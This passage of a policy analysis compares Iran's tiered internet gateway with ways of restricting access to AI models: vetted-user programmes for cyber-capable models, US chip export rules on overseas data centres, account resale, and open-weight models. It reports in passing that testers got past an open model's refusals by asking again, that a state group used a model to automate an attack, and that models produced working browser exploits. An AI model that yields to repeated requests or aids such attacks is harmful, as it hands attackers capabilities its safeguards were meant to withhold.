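| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
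| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals go through Anthropic's identity check. Organisations supply their registration details and attest to having certain security controls. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs proof of its work, such as a recognised accreditation or credit for discovering a published vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Glasswing members move into that tier without new approval for current models.

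The programme opened Mythos-class models to far more people. In April Anthropic admitted about 50 organisations to Mythos Preview, but an independent researcher with a paid subscription can now apply to use a newer Mythos model. Approval comes in tiers, which determine the kinds of request the model's safeguards allow.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) does not list nationality among the reasons for turning organisations down, but Anthropic considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities or compels access. A competent security firm could therefore be rejected because of its government's powers, which are beyond the firm's control. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

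OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to Claw Times, a small news site, it had three levels as of May: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for those protecting critical infrastructure.

Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place at every tier, so a bank's team approved for security work faces the same restrictions as any other customer when it asks about a dangerous pathogen.

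### Appeals, audits and leaks

None of these lists has a published right of appeal to anyone independent. Anthropic's announcements about Glasswing describe no appeal. An organisation rejected from the Cyber Verification Program can reapply after seven days with better evidence, but Anthropic decides again. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

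The executive order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A rejected organisation might sue under another law, but joint selection would make it hard to establish who had rejected it. The developer could say the government made the decision, and the government could reply, as it did in July, that the company made it.

Anthropic does most of the checking of approved users itself. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires it to retain customers' data so that it can look for misuse, and staff can review what its automated systems flag. But some organisations are exempt from data retention and can still use the programme, which leaves Anthropic much less to examine if something goes wrong. Applicants also attest to their own security controls. Some in-house teams submit an outside auditor's security report, but these reports cover the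 organisation's general security, not what its staff do with Claude.

Officials and companies have paid more attention to auditing developers than to auditing approved users. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint commitment that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. The commitment would do little to reveal whether an approved bank or testing firm had shared its access.

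An approved user can always pass access on, as some Iranians with state-approved connections did. Anthropic tries to make this difficult. Defense Access customers must replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen or resold key soon stops working, and from 15 December they can no longer use API keys at all. Customers of Anthropic's API platform in the two higher tiers must already disable them. If one of these organisations exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. These rules would be a serious obstacle to a transfer station, which needs many customers to share each account.

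Anthropic allows two forms of sharing, each of which requires separate approval. A security firm can use Claude to work on a customer's systems, provided its own staff operate the model and the customer sees only finished, reviewed results. A firm with Defense Access can also let customers use a defensive product it has built on Claude, as long as those customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

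For the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI described monitoring and account reviews but no specific penalty for a partner that shared access. The executive order provides for protection against insiders while the government holds a model, but it sets no equivalent rule for trusted partners. The unpublished framework may contain such a rule.

Removing a user also cannot take back what the user has already obtained. If an employee of an approved firm copies working attack code out of Claude and sells it, Anthropic can close the account, but the buyer can keep using the code until the owners of the vulnerable software fix the flaw.

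## Licensing the data centre: export rules on chips, remote computing and model weights

Anthropic and OpenAI can vet the people who use their models, but they have no control over a company that rents chips and trains its own model. The US government has tried to reach such companies through data centre operators, which need American chips. The government can make the supply of chips depend on whom the operators serve, so that they have to check their customers and turn some away. This makes a data centre operator the closest existing equivalent to a licensed national gateway, although it rents out computing power and usually has no control over which model a customer runs.

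### Approved data centres and the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States began approving individual foreign data centres in October 2024. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* let the bureau approve an operator in advance, so that American suppliers could send it advanced chips without applying for a licence each time. The host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The operator accepted scrutiny in return for getting chips faster, and its government took on some of the responsibility.

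On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published its much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners could receive chips without a licence, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could receive almost none. Most countries were in the middle tier, which generally limited each to roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years.

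Small orders could go to most countries without a licence. US regulators measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) put the allowance at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

The scheme also had two kinds of authorisation for data centres. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could get one "universal" authorisation and build around the world, while a company from the middle tier needed a separate authorisation for each country.

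The Diffusion Rule contained the first US control specifically on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and a developer would have needed a licence to put a copy on servers in most countries. Published weights were exempt. The control restricted only where the weights could go, so somebody in Brazil could still have sent questions to a model running in Virginia.

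None of this took practical effect. Companies had 120 days to comply, but when the deadline arrived in May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster recalls that industry and allied governments had protested. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including the control list's separate entry for frontier model weights. Five months earlier, Lutnick had restricted two Claude models by private letter.

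### The rule of November 2026

For years a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS's old advisory opinions on the cloud exempted rented computing power. According to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026), data centres in South-east Asia could legally serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until the government acted. That account may be too simple, because Morrison Foerster note that the new rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal.

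BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. Officials decide each application case by case. Much of the old advice still stands because the rule does not declare that renting out a chip is an export.

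This avoids much of the June dispute over whether using Claude counted as an export, because shipping chips abroad clearly counts as one.

This requirement applies wherever the data centre is. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centres in embargoed countries, but it mainly matters for those elsewhere, since the chips could not lawfully go to China without a licence anyway.

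If an operator takes on a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived, the operator, the owner or whoever else makes the change has to get the licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. US export law counts a new use or a new user within the same foreign country as a transfer, so a chip can need a licence even if it is not moved.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, the equivalent of about 760 H100s or far fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. That is less than half of what one recipient could have imported in a year under the small-order allowance of 2025. The total covers one data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one. Otherwise, an operator could stay under the limit by putting 700 H100s in each of three buildings. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and how sites are added together to be major subjects of public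 comment.

The limit is far too low for training a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips or more, but it does little to stop people from using models. A large open-weight model can run on a few servers with eight chips each, and a Chinese start-up could rent those in Johor without anyone needing a licence for the rental.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media show their users, are exempt at any size.

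The official text uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where most people would say "AI". A footnote attributes this to Executive Order 14434, which replaced the older term with the new one. "Advanced SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI chips, and the phrase does not imply machines that surpass people.

The rule's origin is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The government took no public comments beforehand but is accepting them until 19 January 2027. Even so, the procedure was more open than the "is informed" letter to Anthropic, because every supplier can read the rule.

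### Five countries with a second requirement

The rule added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers there might secretly send the chips on to China. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

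This second requirement applies whoever the customers are. For example, a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a Thai company that will use them to serve Thai hospitals. But companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier reports to the government. Stan says it must do so every month. Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google can get chips without a licence and local operators cannot.

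There is a security argument for the exemption, because Washington can compel an American company to produce its records much more easily than a Thai one. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, and customers who want chips quickly have a reason to go to them.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion. It also asks whether better enforcement of existing controls would have achieved as much as new licences. BIS could publish totals, such as the number of chips it believes went missing in each country, even if it has to keep evidence from open investigations secret for a while.

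### A rental in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor. A Singapore-registered company, wholly owned by a firm in Hangzhou, asks to rent 1,000 of the data centre's H100s to train a language model. The chips total about 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a US licence before it can rent them out. The Singapore registration doesn't remove this requirement, because the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

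Small changes to the facts would change the answer. If the customer wanted 500 chips (7.9 million TPP), the operator could rent them out without this licence, unless another 400 chips at a linked site already served a Chinese company. If the customer were training a recommender system for a shopping app, the exemption would apply. If the full rental had begun before 19 November, the operator would have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An American operator in Johor could import its chips more easily, but would still need the same licence to serve the Hangzhou firm's subsidiary.

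Several of these facts are hard for the operator to see:

| Fact that decides the case | Who knows it best | How someone could conceal it |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | The customer | Nominee owners or a chain of holding companies |
| Amount of computing power | The operator | Several tenants acting for one company, or an undeclared link between sites |
| Who uses the chips | The customer | Subletting to a company the contract does not name |
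| What the chips are doing | The customer | Describing a language model as a recommender system |
| Where the chips are | The operator | False import papers, or moving servers after delivery |

BIS requires "robust due diligence" from operators and chip exporters, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. "Knowledge" in US export law also covers awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately ignores the signs. An operator that accepts a Singapore address without asking further questions may therefore be breaking the rule.

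The operator is better placed than Anthropic to investigate a customer. At an illustrative $2 an hour for each chip, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year, and an operator earning that much from one customer can afford to have lawyers trace the customer's owners. Anthropic can't do that for somebody with a $20 subscription. But an operator that looks too closely may lose one of its largest tenants to a competitor that doesn't.

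The rule covers "indirect" access, which includes subletting, but the operator has to discover the subletting first. Reseller proxies that sell Claude in China present the same difficulty. The recommender exemption may be harder to police. An operator could notice a customer's chips running at full capacity for weeks, as in a large training run, but companies train large recommender systems too. Distinguishing these from other training runs could require inspecting the customer's software, which most tenants would refuse.

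The parent might also be on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. A separate rule would extend the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) has postponed it until 10 January 2027. For now, a parent's listing does not automatically cover its subsidiaries, so a company that expects to be listed can set up a new subsidiary, which BIS then has to find and list separately. The November rule still applies to that subsidiary if its parent is in China and it rents enough chips.

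### Who inspects the data centres

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), so it has a lot to lose from a dispute with Washington. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators that they should comply with the US rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was also asking Washington to clarify the rule and would notify 117 approved data centre projects once it replied officially. The next day a deputy minister promised to review chip shipments with help from customs, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

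By 1 December Johari was asking in parliament how the Americans expected Malaysia to enforce the controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysian regulators and customs had no complete record of Nvidia's customers in the country. Johari asked the United States for a list of importers, which would let Malaysia track shipments in a public registry.

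The licence requirement should partly solve this for new chips, because an application has to name the recipient. But the applications go to Washington, so Malaysia would learn the names only if American officials shared them. American-owned operators are exempt from the requirement, and licensing new shipments does not help locate chips that arrived earlier.

Malaysia can more easily enforce a short blocklist. In November the United States added Megaspeed International and six affiliates to its trade blacklist on suspicion of diverting hardware to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Malaysia then ordered its data centres not to host, lease capacity to or do business with any of the seven. An operator can check seven names in an afternoon, but working out whether an unfamiliar customer has a hidden parent in China takes much longer,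 and the Malaysian government currently has little information to check the operator's answer against.

Singapore makes a similar complaint. Its home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help Singapore investigate suspected false declarations over servers, despite repeated requests. Garekar reports that Singapore is also exploring with US authorities how to arrange "trusted access" for its companies.

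Washington has so far relied more on pressure than on shared information. BIS warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that they could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. These threats give governments good reason to cooperate, but they don't help customs officers identify which shipments to inspect.

That cooperation also has political limits. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts that American companies making chips in Malaysia may have to export them only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He rejects any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. That dispute is about factories, but a government that wants Chinese investment may also be reluctant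 to check its data centres closely for Chinese tenants.

Supporters of the rule emphasise the loophole it closes. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. He is right that the old position made little sense, since the government banned selling a chip to a company that could lawfully rent the same chip across a border. The rule will probably work well against companies that rent openly under their own names, because a large operator has too much to lose by ignoring it. Its effect on hidden owners depends on inspections, and there are no results yet because the rule has been in force for only two weeks.

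### Host governments that agree to the checks in advance

A host government can also accept American conditions before the chips arrive. The 2024 approvals required general assurances from the host country. The United Arab Emirates went further in May 2025, when it and the United States announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The two governments committed to know-your-customer checks on access to the campus's computing power, which they reserved for American cloud companies and approved providers.

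As announced, this is an allowlist that two governments maintain together. It is much closer to a licensed national gateway than anything in Malaysia, where the US applied its rules to data centres that were already full of chips and tenants. The Emirati government knows from the start which operators it must supervise. It also gains a say in who receives computing power in its own country, which it could use for purposes unrelated to China.

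The campus is still only one supplier. A developer in Dubai who is refused computing power there can rent it abroad, or open an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, without the campus operators' permission.

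## Where the Iranian precedent applies to AI models and where it does not

Iran's gateway and the restrictions on AI models differ most in what information about a user is required for access. The table compares the main cases, showing Iran as it was during the 2026 shutdowns.

| | Iran's gateway | Anthropic's ban on China | US order of June 2026 | Vetted-user lists | US chip rule of November 2026 |
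|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the switch | Supreme National Security Council, through TIC | Anthropic | Commerce Department, through Anthropic | The developer, sometimes with the US government | Commerce Department, through suppliers and data centres |
| Default | Refuse | Admit, outside barred regions and owners | Refuse all foreigners | Refuse | Admit small rentals, license large Chinese ones |
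| Unit checked | Packet at the border, person at registration | Account, sometimes person or owner | Person's nationality | Firm or individual | Firm's ultimate parent |
| Time to act | About two hours | One account at a time | Under five hours | Two days to more than two weeks per applicant | Case by case |
| Main leak | Shared and resold connections | Resellers and foreign subsidiaries | None known while the models were off | Shared access, copied results | Hidden owners and subletting |
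| Who pays | Residents and businesses | Users in China, and Anthropic in lost sales | Every customer, including Americans | Defenders left off the list | Data centres and their local customers |
| Appeal | None for users | None known outside the company | US courts, but no ruling | Reapply to the developer | Apply for a licence |

### Fast switches and slow lists

In the two fastest cut-offs, a single operator cut off everybody at once. Central control alone does not explain their speed, since the Commerce Department also controls chip licences centrally but cannot stop a chip that is already running in Johor. A cut-off is fast when users depend continuously on whoever controls access. A phone in Tehran needs TIC for every packet it sends abroad, and a Claude customer needs Anthropic for every answer, but a data centre needs the Commerce Department only when it buys chips or takes on certain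 customers.

Choosing whom to admit took much longer. Filterwatch's *The Fragmented Return* (2026) traces Internet Pro to a July 2025 regulation on "facilitating" digital businesses. *The New Map of Tiered Internet Access in Iran* (Saremifar, 2026) dates the first sales to 25 February 2026, seven months later. Officials had to agree on who deserved access, and companies had to submit written commitments for themselves and each employee they nominated. Identification was probably not the main obstacle, because Iranian operators could already link a SIM card to a named person.

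Two AI cases fit this pattern badly. Commerce took only two weeks to readmit a list of organisations to Mythos 5, and Malaysian data centres could immediately start refusing Megaspeed and its six affiliates. In both cases, somebody had already identified the organisations. Sorting is slow when the gatekeeper has to deal with many users it doesn't know, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### Why the lists grow

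In April 2018 the Iranian authorities approved unfiltered internet for 100 journalists. By spring 2026 a table of access levels that Saremifar examined listed separate classes for researchers, traders, businesses and several kinds of journalist. One class of journalist could use WhatsApp and another apparently could not. The class for business support gave no access to social media, only to the protocols that companies use to connect offices and reach foreign servers.

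The table also had a class for ordinary users, who would get roughly the filtered internet that everyone had before the war. Saremifar interprets some of the classes from short technical labels, so the details are uncertain. The scheme began with members of the Chamber of Commerce, but Filterwatch also found that operators had sent activation messages to ordinary citizens. By then, customers got onto the list less because of their profession than because they were willing to pay and be identified.

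Anthropic's list of approved users has also grown, from about 50 organisations in April, and the company opened applications in October. It had always expected many more defenders to need such tools, so the growth doesn't show that the restriction failed.

GPT-5.6 fits the Iranian precedent worst. Its access list of about 20 companies ended after 13 days, when OpenAI released the model to everyone. OpenAI had a strong reason to end the list because it makes most of its money from a general release. Iran's mobile operators, by contrast, could charge five times the ordinary price for a gigabyte while their list lasted. When general access began to return in May, Filterwatch noticed that MCI had removed the Internet Pro sales page from its website, but could not tell whether the service had ended elsewhere. Exceptions seem to multiply when a restriction lasts long enough to hurt, and more so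 when the people running it can sell those exceptions.

### Resale, and why small error rates matter

Iranians with approved connections resold them, and transfer stations in China now resell Claude accounts. Zhang and colleagues found that buyers of unofficial access cannot be sure which model they get.

Anthropic's strictest tier for security work may be an exception. It allows 25 users per organisation and no API keys, so an approved customer has little that a transfer station would want to buy. There is no known resale from this tier, but it has existed for only two months, and outsiders would find it hard to notice if a customer quietly lent someone a seat.

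The arithmetic is much less favourable for a service open to the public. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 5 million of them held by users it must bar, and its check wrongly passes 2% of the barred users and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. (These figures are assumptions, chosen to make the sums easy.) The check then admits 100,000 barred users and refuses 950,000 permitted ones, so about one in six of the users it refuses is entitled to the service.

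The gateway has still stopped 98% of the 5 million people it was meant to stop. But if each of the 100,000 wrongly admitted accounts resells access to 50 barred users, all 5 million will have access. The only people without it would then be the 950,000 customers the gateway wrongly refused, unless they also went to a reseller.

Changing the assumptions shows what would help:

| Assumptions | Barred users reached |
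|---|---|
| 2% wrongly passed, 50 users per account | 5 million (100%) |
| 0.2% wrongly passed, 50 users per account | 500,000 (10%) |
| 2% wrongly passed, 5 users per account | 500,000 (10%) |
| Nobody wrongly passed, but 1 in 1,000 permitted accounts resold to 50 barred users each | 4.75 million (95%) |

Limiting how many people can share an account helps as much here as making the identity check ten times more accurate. The last row is the hardest case for better sign-up checks, because its resellers are permitted customers who pass honestly under their real names. A provider can catch them only by monitoring how the account is used afterwards, and a company with thousands of employees on one account can look a lot like a transfer station.

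The example exaggerates by assuming that every barred user wants the service and can find a seller. The figure of 50 is also a guess. A flat-rate subscription would probably hit its usage limit well before serving 50 programmers, while an account billed by use could serve many more.

### The user's own state

Iran controls the territory as well as the gateway. When someone in Shiraz sells Starlink access, Iranian police can arrest the seller and Iranian banks can freeze the account. Anthropic can close a Beijing reseller's Claude accounts, but it needs the Chinese authorities to shut down the business, and they have little reason to do so. The US government has the same difficulty enforcing the November chip rule in Malaysia, even though the Malaysian government says it wants to help.

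A supplier state could try licensing a national gateway, with the receiving government supervising the operator and punishing people who bypass it. The Abu Dhabi campus is the closest example. But a government will enforce these rules only while it gets something in return, and China, which Washington most wants to keep out, is the least likely to cooperate.

The provider of a hosted model has an advantage that Iran lacks. TIC controls one route to the internet, but satellites offer another. Every request to a hosted model has to reach a computer that the provider or its cloud partner runs. A Starlink terminal in Shanghai would get a user past China's filters, but the user would still need somebody's Claude account. The provider therefore has fewer kinds of evasion to deal with than Iran: borrowed accounts, substitute models and theft of the weights.

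### What a provider can read

A system at Iran's border has to filter requests by destination and sender. An AI provider receives the question itself and can filter by content, as Fable 5's new classifier does. It can therefore refuse to help with a nerve agent without knowing the user's nationality or whether they are using a relay.

Screening requests works better than checking nationality when the danger lies in particular answers. It does not help to deny a rival country the general benefits of a model, because those benefits come from millions of harmless requests to fix software or draft reports. Restricting access by nationality or ownership makes more sense for that purpose, if the restriction can be enforced.

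Reading requests can also fail to reveal a dangerous task, because someone can split it into innocent-looking parts. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Reading requests may help a company reconstruct such an attack and shut down the accounts, but it does not guarantee that anyone will recognise the attack in time.

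### How many leaks the aim can tolerate

Whether a national gateway that some people can bypass has succeeded depends on its purpose. If Iranian officials wanted to stop protesters from organising, some tens of thousands of Starlink terminals in a country of about 90 million did little to prevent that. But one terminal in the right street could be enough to defeat an attempt to hide killings from the outside world.

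Restrictions on AI have a similar range of aims:

- **Slowing a rival's use.** The gate can leak and still work, provided that it makes access expensive or unreliable for most users. By this measure, Anthropic's ban is doing badly with individual programmers in China, though perhaps better with large companies.
- **Giving defenders a head start.** The gate has to hold only until they have repaired the most serious flaws. A list of vetted users suits this aim well, because a leak after the repairs does much less harm than a leak before them.
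- **Preventing one catastrophe.** A single admitted user could be one too many.

The earlier arithmetic looks much worse for the last of these. Suppose that 500 of the 100 million users would use the model to attempt mass murder, and that a check could detect them with the same error rates. It would refuse 490 of them and admit 10, but it would also refuse about a million innocent customers, more than 2,000 for each dangerous one refused. A real check would probably do worse, because passports don't record what their holders intend.

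Stopping most would-be attackers would be a good reason to keep an inexpensive identity check, especially if few of them have the skill or patience to get around it. But it is a weak reason to rely on one when buying access may take no more skill than shopping on Taobao. For catastrophic misuse, refusing the dangerous request matters more than knowing who sent it, and both fail if the attacker can run a comparable model on their own hardware.

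### Models that need no permission

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

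Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The model scores higher on this index than any closed model released before Claude Fable 5.1, including Fable 5. The United States had barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 less than five months earlier, and now anyone with enough hardware can download and run a model that is more capable by this measure.

In June, however, Washington was worried about hacking, where the gap between open and closed models is wider. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, matched the score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in the summer. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that model about four months behind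 on short exercises and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

These figures depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some open models may therefore look better on public tests than they are in use. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump in hacking ability. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

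A gate around a hosted model seems to provide control for only three months to a year. AISI treats this time as a chance for defenders to prepare. The open models' safeguards did little to slow AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with the DeepSeek model, which did not get as far.

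Open models can already do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, also weakens a gate. Somebody distilling Claude needs access only while collecting its answers, so if Anthropic takes a month to close a leak, they may already have enough. Stolen weights would be worse, since the thief would have the model itself. Iran's gateway doesn't face quite the same problem. Iranians can download a foreign encyclopaedia and keep reading it during a shutdown, but they need a live connection to talk to relatives abroad.

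The persistence of the Chinese grey market, however, suggests that open models are not full substitutes for the models sold there. If they were, programmers in China would have little reason to take risks with unofficial sellers, yet the trade was still busy in October. Some of the demand comes from the low price, but a capability gap of several months evidently matters to professional programmers. Chip controls can also limit how many people use the larger open models.

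Restrictions also make substitutes more attractive. RUSI argues that governments shut out of American models will rely more on open ones, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A country with good substitutes loses less when access to foreign services is cut off. *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* quotes Iran's deputy communications minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, making this point about the internet in May. He said that copying China's closed internet was "in no way feasible" for Iran, because China has over a billion people and a vast digital market of its own. China is in a similarly strong position with AI, so in the long run a ban on foreign models would hurt it less than any other country.

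Governments could try to restrict open models too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it. A ban would not bind Moonshot, and it would take useful tools away from defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*) that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. In the same article, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos has the better argument about hospitals, but it supports delaying the release of dangerous models more than putting a gate around hosted ones.

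### Is a censorship system the wrong precedent?

Someone who works on AI safety might object to the whole comparison. Iran cut off internet access during protests in which the authorities killed many people. A company that refuses to help with a cyberattack is doing something quite different, and putting the two in one table could make reasonable safety rules look sinister or censorship look like ordinary risk management.

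The findings about speed and resale apply to AI gateways even though Iran's network has a different aim. Resold internet connections and resold AI accounts let unapproved users in for the same reason, whatever the restriction is for. The findings about wrongful refusals apply less well, because a censor and a safety regulator weigh those errors differently. Officials in Tehran could accept millions of wrongful refusals, and some presumably saw silencing people as a benefit. An AI company loses a customer each time, and a democratic government may lose votes. Iran's record is therefore weak evidence of how many wrongful refusals a safety rule has to produce.

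The Iranian precedent is most useful as a warning that a gateway's purpose can change after it is built. Iran's tiers of access came from a rule that promised to help digital businesses, and officials later defended privileged access for people who spoke for the government. A licensed gateway for AI could similarly begin by restricting dangerous uses and later exclude unwelcome users, particularly in a country whose government already keeps lists of such people.

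Law can make this less likely. RUSI contrasts the US review of new models, which depends on a classified threshold, with the EU AI Office's powers to demand information and evaluate models, which are set out in published articles of the AI Act. A company or a citizen can read those articles and argue that the office has exceeded its powers.

Having courts is not enough to protect users. When President Pezeshkian ordered the internet reopened in May, a group of officials, reportedly coordinated by the secretary of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, went to Iran's Administrative Justice Court. The court suspended the decision because it considered the headquarters behind it illegal, and said it took no position on whether Iranians should have access. The communications ministry went ahead on the president's written order anyway. Euronews' *Iran's internet flickers back on despite judicial halt,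 reports claim* (2026) describes Iranians as in legal and digital limbo. So the best-known court case about the shutdown came from people who wanted it to continue. Ordinary users struggled even to find out whom to complain about, since officials were under orders not to explain the new headquarters in public, according to a newspaper report relayed by DW.

The bill that lawmakers received on 26 August would concentrate power further by giving the Supreme Council of Cyberspace authority over the gateways. In Alsat's *Irani synon shtrëngimin e kontrollit mbi internetin* (2026), the cybersecurity expert Puyesh Azizeddin objects that the council already writes the rules, enforces them and in a sense judges the results. Anthropic holds much the same powers over its list of approved security users, though a rejected user can go to a competitor.

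### What identity checks collect, and how to limit it

Enforcing any rule about who may use a model requires information about users. Aceto and colleagues conclude that Iran's approvals build surveillance into access in a way that outside measurements can hardly detect. An Iranian commitment form that Saremifar examined goes further by making the subscriber responsible for identifying and logging the people who use its connection, so that a hotel or an employer monitors its users for the state.

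*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes customer logs for cloud companies, which would be a milder version of the same arrangement, backed by penalties that could rise from fines to criminal prosecution. The proposal covers large amounts of computing power, so it would affect few individuals. Applying the same logging to chatbots would link people's verified names to their questions about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Few governments have ever had access to such a record, and a licensed local operator would have trouble refusing to hand it over.

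The simplest safeguard is to check fewer people. Under its security programme, Anthropic requires evidence only from customers who want fewer blocks on security work, and everyone else can use its public models without applying. The June order would have required a check on every user of Fable 5, including those who only wanted it for ordinary tasks such as help with a spreadsheet.

When a service must check a user, it can do so without learning the user's name. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes credentials that allow this. A trusted body, such as a bank or a government office, examines a person's documents and issues a digitally signed credential, which the person keeps on a phone. When a service asks, the phone proves a single fact, such as that the holder is over 18 or has passed an identity check, without disclosing the rest. These systems still have practical problems. *Transparent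 Identity Verification Approach Using MPC and Efficient Credential Status Handling* (2026) mentions the high cost of some blockchain-based versions and proposes having several computers do the verification jointly.

Protecting users' privacy can make enforcement harder, because a provider that cannot tell that 50 accounts belong to the same person cannot stop that person from reselling them. A credential could address this by giving each provider a different but permanent code for the same holder. Anthropic would then recognise a returning reseller without learning the person's name, and could not match its records with OpenAI's. This would not stop a poor person from renting out a genuine credential, as people already do with their faces.

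As further safeguards, a provider could delete copies of documents after verifying them, store identities separately from conversations, and let an independent body hear appeals. It could also publish how many people it refused, on what grounds, and how often a government asked for user data. Kerry recalls that American companies began publishing such reports after the Snowden revelations, and that the reports showed a modest number of government requests.

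None of this restrains the body that issues the credential. If a supplier state accepted only credentials from the user's own government, that government could shut a critic out of every frontier model by refusing to issue them a credential. The provider would see only a customer who had failed to qualify.
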